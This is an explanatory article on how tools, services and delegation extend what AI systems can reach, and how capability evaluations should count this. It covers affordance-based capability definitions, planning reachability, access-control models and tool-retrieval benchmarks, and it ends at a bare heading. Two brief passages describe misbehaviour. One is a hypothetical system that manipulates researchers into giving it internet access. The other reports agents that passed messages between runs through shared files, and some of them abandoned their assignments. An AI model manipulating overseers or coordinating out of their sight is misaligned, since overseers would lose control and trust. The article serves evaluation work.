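# How tools, services and other agents extend what an AI system can do, and how evaluations should account for it

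## What an AI system does by itself and what it can reach

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Companies, governments and outside testers use these evaluations to judge, among other things, whether a new system could help someone do serious harm. In the simplest kind, the tester gives the system a task, collects the answer and grades it. This can miss a good deal, because a system that cannot do a task itself may still get it done by using existing software, writing new software, calling a service someone else runs, or handing the work to another AI system or a person.

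*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, Apollo Research, November 2023) gives an example from arithmetic. A language model such as GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers by itself, but if it can browse the web, it can enter them into an online calculator and read off the sum. Testers who evaluate the model without web access would therefore record a failure on a task that it can complete for users who let it browse.

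Apollo's six-digit example is out of date, though it would still work with longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) gave models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 100 sums at every length from one digit to 100 and told them to write just the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. By the end of October 2026, models could add much longer numbers. In *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each got 20 out of 20 sums right at 10, 30 and 100 digits. Errors began at 300 digits, and at 1,000 digits Gemini 4 Argon got only nine out of 20 right, mostly because it ran out of room to work. The two experiments are not quite comparable, since Mohsenvand's models were newer and could also reason for up to 32,768 tokens (the word fragments that models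 read and write) before answering.

### The parts, and one tool call

The model is the trained neural network. It takes in text, and sometimes images, and outputs text. By itself it cannot open a web page or run a program. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model, which prompts it, runs its tool calls, stores its notes and determines when it stops. Some engineers call the scaffold a harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the two words as synonyms, while Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) reports that people in the field mix them up. An AI system is the model together with its scaffold, prompts, stored data and tools. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, acting and then observing what happened. Anthropic notes that anyone who tests an agent is testing the scaffold and the model together.

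A tool is a program the agent can call, with stated inputs and outputs. A service is a function that someone else runs at the agent's request, such as a hosted solver or a laboratory that takes orders. Delegation means handing part of a task to another agent or a person and using the result.

OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, breaks a tool call into five steps. With a calculator in place of the guide's weather service, they run as follows:

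1. The application sends the model the question, "What is 482,917 + 365,408?", along with a description of a tool named "add" that takes two numbers.
2. The model puts out a tool call instead of an answer: the name "add" and the two numbers.
3. The application runs the code behind "add" and gets 848,325.
4. The application sends the model a second request, which contains the earlier exchange and this result.
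5. The model writes its reply to the user, or makes another tool call if the task needs one.

The tool does all the adding. The network has to recognise that the tool fits, fill in the inputs and copy the result into the reply. This is much easier than carrying digits through a long sum, but the network can still make a mistake at each step. When Bie and colleagues looked at Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, the model usually wrote a short Python script to get the sum. The occasional remaining errors came from cases where it skipped the tool or miscopied the output.

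### Absolute, contextual and reachable capability

To say what changes when a model gets a browser, Sharkey and colleagues borrow the word "affordance". A system's available affordances are the "environmental resources and opportunities for influencing the world" that it has. Internet access is one, and so is a code interpreter or a robot arm. They then define capability three times over:

- Contextual capabilities are the behaviours that a system could exhibit right now, with its current affordances in its current surroundings. A system with no internet connection is not contextually capable of browsing the web.
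- Reachable capabilities include all of those, plus whatever the system could do with any further affordances that it could eventually make available from where it is. Six-digit addition belongs here for a model that cannot add but can browse.
- Absolute capabilities are the behaviours that a system could exhibit given any hypothetical set of affordances, whether or not it can get to them. A chatbot saved in cold storage, which nobody has loaded, is absolutely capable of chatting and neither contextually nor reachably capable of it.

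Each set contains the one before it. All three concern what a system could do. Sharkey and colleagues use the term "propensity" for what it tends to do, which is a separate matter. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request may still be capable of fulfilling it.

Writers use "affordance" in different senses. For the psychologist James Gibson, who coined the term, an affordance depends on the agent as much as on the surroundings. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. Apollo's definition emphasizes the surroundings, and Gibson's is a useful corrective for testers because a calculator page is useless to a system that cannot operate its buttons. A governance framework, *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), counts an agentic system's components and design as affordances and code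 execution as a capability.

A direct-invocation test asks the system to do a task itself, with no chance to look for tools or helpers. In Apollo's scheme, it samples contextual capability in a deliberately minimal environment. A pass also demonstrates reachable capability, since whatever a system can do now it can also reach. A failure doesn't show that the task is out of reach, because the test prevented the system from gaining further affordances. The system may even have the contextual capability, as a better prompt might have drawn out the right answer. Sharkey and colleagues make the same point about absolute capability, which behavioural tests can show to be present but cannot conclusively show to be absent.

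Supplying tools lets a test cover more of what an agent can do, but does not necessarily show what the agent could reach beyond them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts safety tests by what they give the agent: text alone, a fixed set of tools, a broad or extensible set that includes running code, or long-range planning with memory that persists between interactions. It warns that a model that is safe with text alone may become unsafe once it has tools. AgentHarm, a benchmark in the second group, supplies 104 synthetic tools. If an agent can use these tools but cannot obtain others, the test still measures contextual capability.

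### Where the definitions strain

Absolute capability is the problematic term, because its definition allows any hypothetical affordance, however much of the work that affordance does. If a contractor would build whatever an email asked for, any model that could write the email would be absolutely capable of building a bridge. On this broad reading, nearly every language model has nearly every capability, and the term no longer distinguishes strong systems from weak ones.

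Sharkey and colleagues seem to want a narrower definition of absolute capability. They expect absolute capability to grow during training. They also argue that researchers who could look inside a network and see that it held no knowledge of dangerous pathogens could predict that the system would be unable to give instructions for making a bioweapon when asked. That prediction is safe only if looking the instructions up does not count. In the calculator example, outside help does count. Addition is a reachable capability, and all reachable capabilities are also absolute ones, so addition is an absolute capability even of a model that cannot add by itself.

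One solution is to describe the behaviour more narrowly. The model can operate a calculator page, and this ability produces the correct sum when a calculator is available. Defined this way, absolute capability is limited and is a fact about the system. However, it no longer shows which results the system can bring about, which is usually what a tester wants to know.

What a system does by itself is still hard to separate in practice from what it can reach. Apollo holds that a new prompt can change a system's absolute capability, but new affordances do not. A plugin normally adds both an affordance, in the form of an interface, and a prompt that explains how to use it.

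Reachable capability is closer to what the tester wants to know, but it depends on what the surroundings offer. If the 2023 model that cannot add is moved from a computer with a browser to a sealed machine with no network or code interpreter, six-digit addition drops out of reach, even though the model itself is unchanged. The surroundings also change with time. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studied 177,000 tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. It notes that once coding agents build tools for other agents, the supply of tools is no longer limited by human developers. A task found to be out of reach in March may be within reach by December.

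Apollo's definition also uses the word "eventually" but sets no limit on hours, money or attempts and gives no success rate. An agent that can open a calculator in two clicks and one that would need six months to earn the money for a service both count as reaching their goal. Testers have to supply the missing limits, and a formal account that treats reach as a set of attainable goals has to include them.

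People are part of an AI system's surroundings too. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system whose only outlet is a terminal for exchanging messages with researchers. If it is capable enough, it may be able to manipulate them into giving it internet access. Its reachable capabilities would then be dangerously large even though its contextual capabilities were small, and an evaluator who only listed the software on the machine would miss the difference.

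### Four routes

An agent can find and use existing tools. For example, an agent asked to open a document in a file format from the 1990s could search the web, find a free converter and run it. OpenAI's interface has a more limited version of this, in which developers can leave rarely used tools unloaded and the model searches for the ones it needs and loads them.

If an agent can't find a tool for a task, it can write one. The Python scripts that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to do its sums are a very simple example. An everyday example is a script that renames several thousand holiday photos by the date they were taken.

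Calling a service is different because the provider keeps control of the method. For example, an agent planning a delivery round sends forty addresses to a route-planning company and gets back the order of the stops. The agent doesn't need to know how to plan a route, and the company may charge for the request, keep a record of it or refuse it.

The last route is to ask another agent or a person. If an agent cannot tell whether a local shop has a spare part in stock, it can write to the shop and use the reply. If it is given a letter in a language it handles badly, it can pass the letter to another agent that translates well.

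The routes can overlap. An agent can use an online calculator as a tool, for example, while its host runs it as a service. For a tester, the label matters less than whether the test allowed the agent to use the route.

### Why a missed route matters

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the assessments in its members' safety frameworks as checks on whether a model has any of certain prespecified capabilities. The results inform what the developer does next. Suppose a tester reports, based on a direct-invocation test, that a system cannot do some dangerous task, and the company then releases the system with a browser and a code interpreter. Whoever approved the release relied on a result about a different set of affordances. Overlooking a route to the task can only make the system look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is.

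An AI system's affordances multiply after release, because users bring scaffolds, accounts and tools that the testers never saw. This is one reason Sharkey and colleagues want an audit whenever someone proposes to change a system's affordances.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, frames the tester's question as what a model can enable a particular actor, or in some cases the model itself, to accomplish. It compares the actor's money, expertise, materials and access to a ladder with some rungs missing. AI can fill in rungs by writing code, troubleshooting or integrating tools. The same model may greatly help a laboratory that lacks one rung but do little for a novice who lacks most of them.

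Counting everything a model can do with tools can overstate what the model itself adds. Anyone with a browser could already use the web calculator. CSIS accounts for this by asking what risk the model adds beyond the tools an actor already has, and for six-digit addition it adds none. An agent does add risk when the hard part was finding the right tools and getting them to work together, because the agent takes over that work. Software can't supply everything an actor needs, however. A model may explain how to enrich uranium, as CSIS notes, but the person asking still has no centrifuges or fissile material.

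## Reach as a set of attainable goals

Apollo's definition of reachable capability does not include a method for working out what a system can reach. Researchers in automated planning have studied a simpler version of that problem for decades. Their usual notation comes from STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson described in 1971.

In this notation, a state is a finite set of facts, and anything missing from the set is false. An operator is a step that changes the state. In *The FF Planning System*, Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) write each operator as three lists: the preconditions that must all be true before the step is possible, the facts it adds, and the facts it deletes. A planning task consists of the available operators, an initial state and some goals. A plan is a sequence of operators that leads from the initial state to one containing every goal, and a goal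 is within reach if it has a plan.

### A loan, an equation and a solver

Suppose someone asks an agent for the monthly interest rate on a £10,000 loan with 48 monthly repayments of £250. The agent can turn the question into an equation:

10,000 = 250 × (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁴⁸) / r

No simple formula gives r directly, and this agent is bad at long numerical work. It can search the web, though, and an equation solver would find the rate, about 0.77%, in an instant. The task has three operators, none of which deletes anything:

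| Operator | Needs | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Write the equation | question | equation |
| Find a solver | web access | solver |
| Run the solver | equation, solver | answer |

Writing the equation is a direct action, a step the agent can take immediately with what it already has. Finding a solver makes a further step possible but does not change the question itself.

An evaluator can compute what is reachable by starting with the initial facts, adding the effects of every operator whose preconditions are already in the set, and repeating with the larger set until a round adds nothing new. Here the initial facts are the question and web access. The first round adds the equation and the solver, the second adds the answer, and the third adds nothing. A direct-invocation test removes web access, so the first round adds only the equation, the second adds nothing, and the answer is not reachable.

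### What it takes to call a goal unreachable

This calculation ignores deletions, which makes no difference to the loan but often matters elsewhere. *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) gives the example of a vehicle that burns fuel. If driving never uses up fuel, the vehicle can always take the shortest road, so the calculation finds shortcuts that fail in reality. Similarly, an agent with one free credit and two paid services can get the result of either service but not both, yet the calculation would count both as attainable together.

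In return, the calculation is fast. Facts only accumulate, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of operators, and Hoffmann and Nebel proved that finding a plan this way takes polynomial time. The calculation can include facts that are actually unreachable. But as long as no operator needs a fact to be false, it includes everything a real plan could make true, so if a goal never turns up, no sequence of the listed operators can reach it.

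A goal outside the computed set is unreachable only if the list of operators is complete. Suppose a tester cuts off the web, runs the calculation and reports that the interest rate is out of reach. If the agent can run code, it could still find the rate by writing ten lines of Python that guess a value, check whether it is too high or too low, and keep narrowing the range. The tester calculated correctly but left "write a program" off the list.

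Deciding exactly whether a plan exists, with deletions included, is much harder. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. A plan may need exponentially many steps, but a program can check whether one exists without storing the whole plan. To find out whether one state can lead to another within a million steps, it can try each possible halfway state in turn and repeat the check on each half. This takes only about 20 levels of halving, but trying all the halfway states takes a long time.

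The result holds even if every operator has only two preconditions and two effects. Bylander also assumes that the planner knows the initial state and every operator, and that every step works. The result describes the worst case, however, and Hoffmann and Nebel observed that for nearly all the planning benchmarks then in use, a program could in principle find a plan in polynomial time. A tester can also bound reach without calculating it exactly, since the fast calculation gives an upper limit and every successful run by a real agent gives a lower one.

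### Success rates, retries and second routes

Real agents sometimes fail at steps they can do. Suppose the loan agent writes the right equation 90% of the time, finds a working solver 80% of the time and, given both, gets the right answer from the solver 95% of the time. The whole route succeeds 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 68.4% of the time.

If the agent gets three independent tries and a perfect checker, which always identifies a right answer, it fails only if all three tries fail. The probability of that is 0.316³, or about 3.2%, so its success rate rises to 96.8%. Alternatively, it could try the solver once and then fall back on writing its own program. If the program works half the time, independently of whether the solver works, the agent succeeds 1 − 0.316 × 0.5 = 84.2% of the time.

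These figures are too high if the failures have a common cause. An agent that misreads a question once is likely to misread it again. In the extreme case, it always writes the right equation for nine questions out of ten and never does for the tenth. Retrying then helps only with the search and the solver, which together work 76% of the time. Three tries succeed 0.9 × (1 − 0.24³) = 88.8% of the time, and more tries can't raise this above 90%. Adding the second route also helps less if the program starts from the same equation. Even if that route still works half the time overall, the combined success rate drops from 84.2% to 80.4%.

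Perfect checkers are also hard to find. The obvious check is to put the rate back into the equation and see whether the two sides match, which catches a faulty solver but not a wrong equation. If the agent writes a new equation on each of its three tries and stops at the first answer that passes, it again gets the right answer 88.8% of the time, but in almost 10% of cases it now returns a wrong answer that passed the check.

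### Limits on work and input

Nothing so far limits how many tries the agent gets. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) builds limits into the definition of capability. For each task, the evaluator sets a required level of performance, a work budget and a maximum length for the task input. This input covers any extra instructions or data the system receives for that run. The system can reach the target if some permitted input within the length limit leads it to the required performance within the budget. Its capability on a list of targets is the set it can reach.

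Let w(q, λ) be the least work the system needs to reach performance level q, given an input of at most λ symbols. If no permitted input lets the system reach q, w is infinite. With a work budget of b, the target is within reach when w(q, λ) ≤ b, which replaces Apollo's "eventually" with explicit numerical limits.

The bound on input limits how much of the work the input can do for the system. If the input has room for the answer, the system may only have to copy it. Smaller hints also replace some of the work. If a tester names a good solver in the prompt, the loan agent no longer has to search for one, and its success rate rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5% on an easier task. If the agent had instead saved the solver's address after an earlier job, Sunehag would count the address as part of the agent's stored state and saving it as learning.

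For systems whose answers vary from run to run, Sunehag adds a required success rate and looks for the smallest budget that achieves it. He compares two systems that check each answer perfectly and make independent attempts that each take the same amount of work. To be 90% reliable, the one that succeeds on 10% of its attempts needs a budget for 22, while the one that succeeds on 40% needs a budget for five. The loan agent needs three tries to be 95% reliable. If each try takes 8,000 units of work, the interest rate is beyond its capability with a budget of 20,000 units but within it with 24,000.

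A tester can't get the budget for a long route by adding up the budgets for its steps. In another of Sunehag's examples, two independent steps always succeed, and each takes one unit of work 90% of the time and 11 units otherwise. To finish within budget 90% of the time, either step alone needs one unit, but the two together need 12, because two units are enough for both only 81% of the time.

All these numbers depend on the system boundary, the evaluator's decision about which parts count as the system under test. Suppose that in one successful try the model and scaffold do 8,000 units of work while the solver, running on someone else's computer, does 50,000. With a budget of 20,000 units and a boundary around the model and scaffold, the interest rate is within reach. If the evaluator also includes the solver, the same run takes 58,000 units and far exceeds the budget. If the evaluator draws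 the boundary around the model alone, the scaffold's work no longer counts, but its prompts become input, including the one that contains the solver's result. The model then only has to write an equation and copy a number, and under a tight enough input bound it could not receive the number at all. Sunehag's remedy is to fix the boundary before making any comparison, though this doesn't settle how much of the credit belongs to the model.

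A boundary can also enclose several agents. In Sunehag's smallest case, two components each receive one bit and have to report whether the bits differ. Neither can do this reliably alone. With fixed roles, one sends its bit and the other reports, which takes 13 operations. Without roles, both send and both report, which takes 18. A single process that sees both bits needs five. An evaluator who tested each component separately would conclude that the goal is unattainable, even though the pair can reach it.

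The definition also makes it much easier to show that a target is within reach than that it isn't. One successful run proves that the least work needed is no more than the work done in that run. To prove that the target is out of reach, an evaluator has to show that no permitted input would achieve it within the budget.

### Permission and authority

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem in working out who could access what. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, distinguishes permission, or direct access to something, from authority, the ability to cause effects on it. *Object-Capability as a Means of Permission and Authority in Software Systems* (2019) shows the difference in a short program. An object b has a direct reference to another object, a, and a method that increases a number stored in a. A third object, d, has a reference only to b, but it can change a by calling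 b's method, so it has authority over a without permission. An object c can also have permission on a without authority over it, if c has no method that changes a.

An agent that can't open a company's accounts but can send requests to a bookkeeping agent is in the same position as d. Its authority depends on which requests the bookkeeping agent will carry out. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro) criticises earlier analyses for looking only at the graph of who has access to what. Researchers had used that approach to "prove" that some systems could not enforce basic policies such as revoking access. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) defines separate bounds for current and eventual access, much as Apollo separates contextual from reachable capability.

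Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could always work out what access subjects could eventually gain. They describe a computer system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. Commands change the table, as when a subject named Sam creates two files and then gives another subject, Joe, the right to run one and read the other. A command may first check that certain rights are present, and it can then add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects, so it is in effect a planning operator.

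Their safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that did not already have it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every protection system, by showing how to build one that imitates any given Turing machine, an idealised computer with an endless tape. A chain of subjects represents the tape, and commands create more subjects when the machine needs more tape. A right leaks exactly when the machine enters its final state, and no algorithm can predict that for all machines. If no command can create anything, the question becomes decidable but is PSPACE-complete, like exact planning.

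The proof still allows answers for particular systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems whose commands each make a single change, though they considered such systems too restricted to be interesting. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in a proof about how hard that case is.

The take-grant model gets a much faster answer by fixing the rules in advance. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes it as a graph whose arrows carry rights. A subject with the "take" right over something can copy any right that thing holds. A subject with the "grant" right can pass on its own rights. Subjects can also create new points in the graph and remove rights. An algorithm can then decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a subject could ever acquire a given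 right. *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security* (Lipton and Snyder, 1977) gives one such result.

When every point in the graph is a subject, the right can reach one of them if another holds it and a chain of take and grant arrows links the two, whichever way the arrows point. A grant arrow only allows giving, but Snyder shows how a right can travel backwards along one. Suppose a can grant rights to c, and c can grant rights to b. To get c's right over b, a creates a drop box, d, and gives c the right to put things in it. Then c puts its right over b into d, and a takes it out.

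### What carries over to language-model agents

Language-model agents have already used a drop box. Sunehag recounts how OpenAI's agents, in hundreds of separate training and evaluation runs, used shared files as message boards to pass findings and tasks to later runs. Some agents abandoned their own assignments to work on the collective projects they read about there. The runs look isolated if an evaluator lists only each run's own tools and leaves out the files that they can all read and write.

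Harrison and colleagues also advise removing "reliable" subjects, such as a file's owner, from the table before testing it. An owner can always give away access to the file, so including the owner makes every system look unsafe. An evaluator who asks whether an agent could get onto the internet must likewise decide whether to leave out the administrator who could switch it on. Leaving the administrator out is reasonable only if the agent could not trick or persuade them, which was the danger in Apollo's example of the researchers at a terminal.

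Snyder's measure of "conspiracy", the smallest number of subjects that must act for a right to reach its new holder, should also transfer to agents. A route that needs one careless assistant is more worrying than one that needs five people to cooperate.

The theorems carry over less well. Undecidability depends on unlimited room to create new subjects and objects. Real computers have limits, although Harrison and colleagues point out that these don't make the question easy. The linear-time answer depends on knowing all the rules. Nobody can list every program a language-model agent might write, every website it might find or every favour it might ask, so the linear-time test covers only the channels the evaluator thought to include.

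Access models also assume that anyone who holds a right can use it correctly. The loan agent may have full access to a solver and still send it the wrong equation. Even a complete map of an agent's access would therefore show only which routes to a goal are open. Evaluators have to run the agent to find out how often it reaches the goal.

These models describe people least accurately. Snyder's basic test for sharing assumes that every subject cooperates perfectly, but a person who receives a request from an agent may refuse it, misunderstand it, or agree only the third time the agent asks.

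## Finding a tool and using it

In the loan example, finding an equation solver was a single step with an 80% chance of success. A real agent goes through several steps to find a tool, and an evaluator who supplies the solver skips most of them.

### From catalogue to result

An agent with ten tools can keep a full description of each in its prompt, but this gets expensive as the number grows. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, describes a setup of 58 tools for GitHub, Slack and three other products. Their definitions fill about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The alternative is to keep the definitions in a catalogue outside the prompt and search it when a need comes up. If a user wants the sound of an online video as an MP3 file, the process runs roughly like this:

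1. The catalogue has an entry for each tool, with its name, a short description and the inputs it takes. One entry describes a video downloader that can "extract audio tracks".
2. The model or the scaffold writes a query, such as "convert video to MP3".
3. A search program ranks the entries against the query. A keyword method such as BM25 looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight. An embedding method turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then compares the lists.
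4. The scaffold loads the full definitions of the top few entries into the prompt.
5. The model picks a tool and writes a call, which the scaffold runs.
6. The model uses the result to answer the user, make another call or search again.

The wording of the query affects how well a search finds the right tools. *Plan or Retrieve First?* (2026) compared two approaches on a catalogue of 46,984 tools. Searching with the user's own request worked better when the task needed one tool. When the task needed several, it worked better to have the model briefly describe the tools it would need and search with those descriptions, probably because a request to plan a trip to Lisbon, for example, may never mention timetables or exchange rates. The extra step roughly doubled the cost.

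Ranking each entry separately can also go wrong on such tasks. An agent that has to book a flight and a hotel might get five excellent flight-search tools and nothing for the hotel. *Tools Are Not Islands* (2026) therefore argues that a search program should score whole sets of tools.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many of these catalogues consist of tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that provides a group of related tools. A GitHub server, for example, might have one tool that lists reported bugs and another that proposes a change to the code. When an application connects to the server, it requests the tools' names, descriptions and inputs, which arrive in a standard format. It can put these in the model's prompt or add them to a searchable catalogue. When the model calls a tool, the application forwards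 the call to the server and returns the result to the model.

Because the format is standard, a developer can write a server once and many applications can use it. By 2025 there were more than 10,000 MCP servers. MCP standardises how an application lists and calls tools, but leaves the choice of tool to the model and its scaffold. That choice depends heavily on the tools' descriptions, which are often poor. *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 97% of MCP tool descriptions have at least one flaw.

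### Three chances multiplied

The chance that an agent succeeds with a tool it has to find is a product of three others:

P(success) = P(retrieve) × P(select, if retrieved) × P(execute, if selected)

The first is the chance that the agent's searches find the tool, or all of the tools if the task needs several. The second is the chance that the agent picks the right tool from those it has loaded. The third is the chance that it fills in the inputs correctly, handles any errors and uses the result properly.

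The loan agent's 80% chance of finding a solver covers the first two. The search might always return a working solver that the agent picks 80% of the time, or it might return one 80% of the time and the agent always picks it. A better search program would help only in the second case.

In *LiveMCPBench*, Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people sort the failures of two Claude models by cause. Some failures started with a bad query. An agent that had to summarise the day's news and save it as a PDF might search for one tool that did both, when the catalogue had separate tools for news and PDFs. In other cases the query was good but the search missed the right tool, for instance because it did not connect "convert to MP3" with "extract audio tracks". Both kinds are retrieval failures, and the second accounted for nearly half of all failures.

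An agent can choose the wrong tool when several look alike. Anthropic gives the example of "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel", which an agent can easily mix up. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) notes that several tools may seem to fit equally well until the agent tries them.

A tool call can fail on a small detail. Mo and colleagues describe an agent that found the right tool for saving a file but supplied an input called "path name" when the tool expected "path". Adding examples of correct calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on complicated inputs from 72% to 90% in Anthropic's internal tests.

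Retrieving every tool a task needs gets harder as the task needs more of them. If a search finds each tool 90% of the time, independently of the others, it finds all the tools for a five-tool task only 59% of the time.

### Searching or loading everything

With Anthropic's tool search, the model starts with only a search tool and perhaps a few others it uses often. In Anthropic's example of a setup with more than 50 tools, this cut the context used before any work began from about 77,000 tokens to about 8,700. In internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Claude Opus 4.5.

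In the comparison runs, the models' prompts already included every tool, so retrieval was certain and searching could only make it less likely. The improvement must therefore have come from selection and execution, presumably because the models had fewer similar tools to confuse and more free space in their context. Opus 4.5 gained less, perhaps because it handled a crowded prompt better, though it also had less room to improve. Anthropic does not describe the tasks, so it is hard to tell how much other catalogues would benefit.

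Other tests also show that accuracy falls as more tools are loaded. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), a model with every tool loaded chose correctly 92.4% of the time from 15 tools but 78.2% of the time from 640. With 752 or more of Alibaba Cloud's own tools, the definitions no longer fitted in the model's context window. At 3,616 tools, a hybrid search led to the right choice 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a search using embeddings alone.

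According to Anthropic's current developer documentation, tool selection gets worse once more than 30 to 50 tools are loaded. The company's agent software now searches for tools by default, loads up to five per search and accepts catalogues of up to 10,000. A user can therefore give an agent far more tools than any tester is likely to try one by one.

### Two benchmarks, with and without the search

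Mo and colleagues built LiveMCPBench to include the search. It has 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or looking for tickets, and 527 tools on 70 MCP servers. The agent can search whenever it likes and gets five tools back each time. The search compares the query with the description of each tool and with that of its server, then combines the two similarities:

score = server similarity × tool similarity × the larger of the two

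The formula therefore gives a higher score to a tool with one strong match than to a tool with two middling ones. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.324, while 0.6 and 0.6 give 0.216, although both pairs multiply to 0.36.

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4 71% and GPT-5 53%. The other nine models scored between 31% and 48%. Another model graded the runs and agreed with human graders about 80% of the time. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

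Search settings also affect success on the benchmark. When each search returned one tool instead of five, Sonnet 4's success rate dropped from 79% to 64%. Returning ten instead of five made no difference. Sonnet 4 searched about three times per task, while Gemini 2.5 Pro searched 1.4 times and completed 41% of the tasks. But more searching does not always help, since Opus 4 searched more than Sonnet 4 and did worse.

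*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) has agents choose tools from a small set rather than search a large catalogue. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks written by human experts, with 220 tools on 36 servers. For each task, the agent receives between six and 37 tools, which include the two to eight it needs and plausible distractors. The request never names a tool, so the agent has to work out which ones to use. An answer passes if it earns at least 75% of the credit on a checklist of facts.

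The 20 models in the paper passed between 40.2% and 82.2% of the tasks. Scale AI, which runs the benchmark, has since added newer models to its leaderboard, including Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. The margins of error are about two points, so the top two could easily be in the reverse order.

The testing setup also affects scores. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the model that grades the answers, began retrying calls after temporary tool errors, and replaced the 20-turn limit with a limit of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 62.3% to 69.8%.

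Bandi and colleagues attribute 63% of the failures to what they call cognitive problems, such as misunderstanding the task, stopping too early or combining the results wrongly. The agent chose the wrong tool in only 9% of failures and called no tool at all in 10.5%. OpenAI's o3 Pro was unusual in that it called no tool in 40% of its failures.

These results differ from those of LiveMCPBench, where retrieval was the main problem, because retrieval always succeeds in MCP-Atlas. All of its failures therefore have to come from selection and execution. A company that read only the MCP-Atlas results might work on its agent's reasoning when its users' main problem was a bad search program.

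### The same tasks with and without hand-picked tools

The two benchmarks use different tasks and models, so subtracting one score from the other would not isolate the effect of retrieval. Kamiński and colleagues measured that effect on the same tasks in July 2026. In their main test, 24 models attempted 750 tasks with the necessary tools already supplied, and a task counted as solved only if the model succeeded three times in a row. The best model solved 51% of the tasks.

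They then gave four models a single attempt at each of 150 of the tasks under different conditions. In the first, the agent had about eight hand-picked tools, including the ones it needed. In the others, those tools were in a catalogue of 1,168. A search program compared the user's request with every entry and gave the agent the 4, 8, 16 or 32 closest matches. In another condition, a router chose servers first and then tools. One model also attempted the tasks with all 1,168 tools loaded. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model passed.

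| Tools the agent received | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | MiniMax-M3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8, hand-picked | 37.3 | 42.7 | 44.0 | 54.0 |
| 4 from search | 16.7 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 22.7 |
| 8 from search | 21.3 | 24.7 | 24.0 | 30.7 |
| 16 from search | 24.0 | 33.3 | 31.3 | 38.0 |
| 32 from search | 28.7 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| Chosen by the router | 28.0 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.0 |
| All 1,168 | not run | not run | 36.0 | not run |

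Each figure has a margin of error of about eight points, but the pattern is consistent. Replacing eight hand-picked tools with eight from the search lowered the models' scores by between 16 and 23 points. Skill at using a tool doesn't help an agent if the search fails to return that tool. Qwen, the strongest model with hand-picked tools, lost the most, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from about 17 points to nine.

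The MiniMax-M3 results show separate losses from retrieval and distraction. Replacing eight hand-picked tools with eight from the search lowered the score by 20 points. The number of tools stayed the same, so this loss came from retrieval. Giving the model all 1,168 tools kept the necessary ones available but lowered the score by eight points compared with the hand-picked set, which is the loss from distraction. For this model, loading every tool worked better than a search that returned eight, the opposite of what Anthropic found with its own models. One possible reason is that Claude wrote its own queries, while here the program searched once with the user's request.

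Kamiński and colleagues also found that the search returned everything a task needed for 37% of tasks when it retrieved four tools, 48% with eight, 63% with 16 and 75% with 32. Multiplying the models' scores with hand-picked tools by 48% gives a prediction of 18% to 26% for the eight-tool search. The models actually scored 21% to 31%, probably because both the search and the models do better on tasks that need few tools. An evaluator who measures retrieval and tool use on different sets of tasks can therefore get the wrong answer by multiplying the two results.

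Of 1,905 attempts at tasks for which the search had missed a necessary tool, only one passed. This is weaker evidence than it seems that agents need those tools, because the benchmark would usually fail an agent that found a completely different route to the goal. To keep conditions equal, it replays recorded results and returns an error for any call with no close match in the recording. It also gives credit only for a listed tool or a listed equivalent. People who checked one model's runs would have passed half of those that the automatic scorer failed.

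### Finding and calling are separate skills

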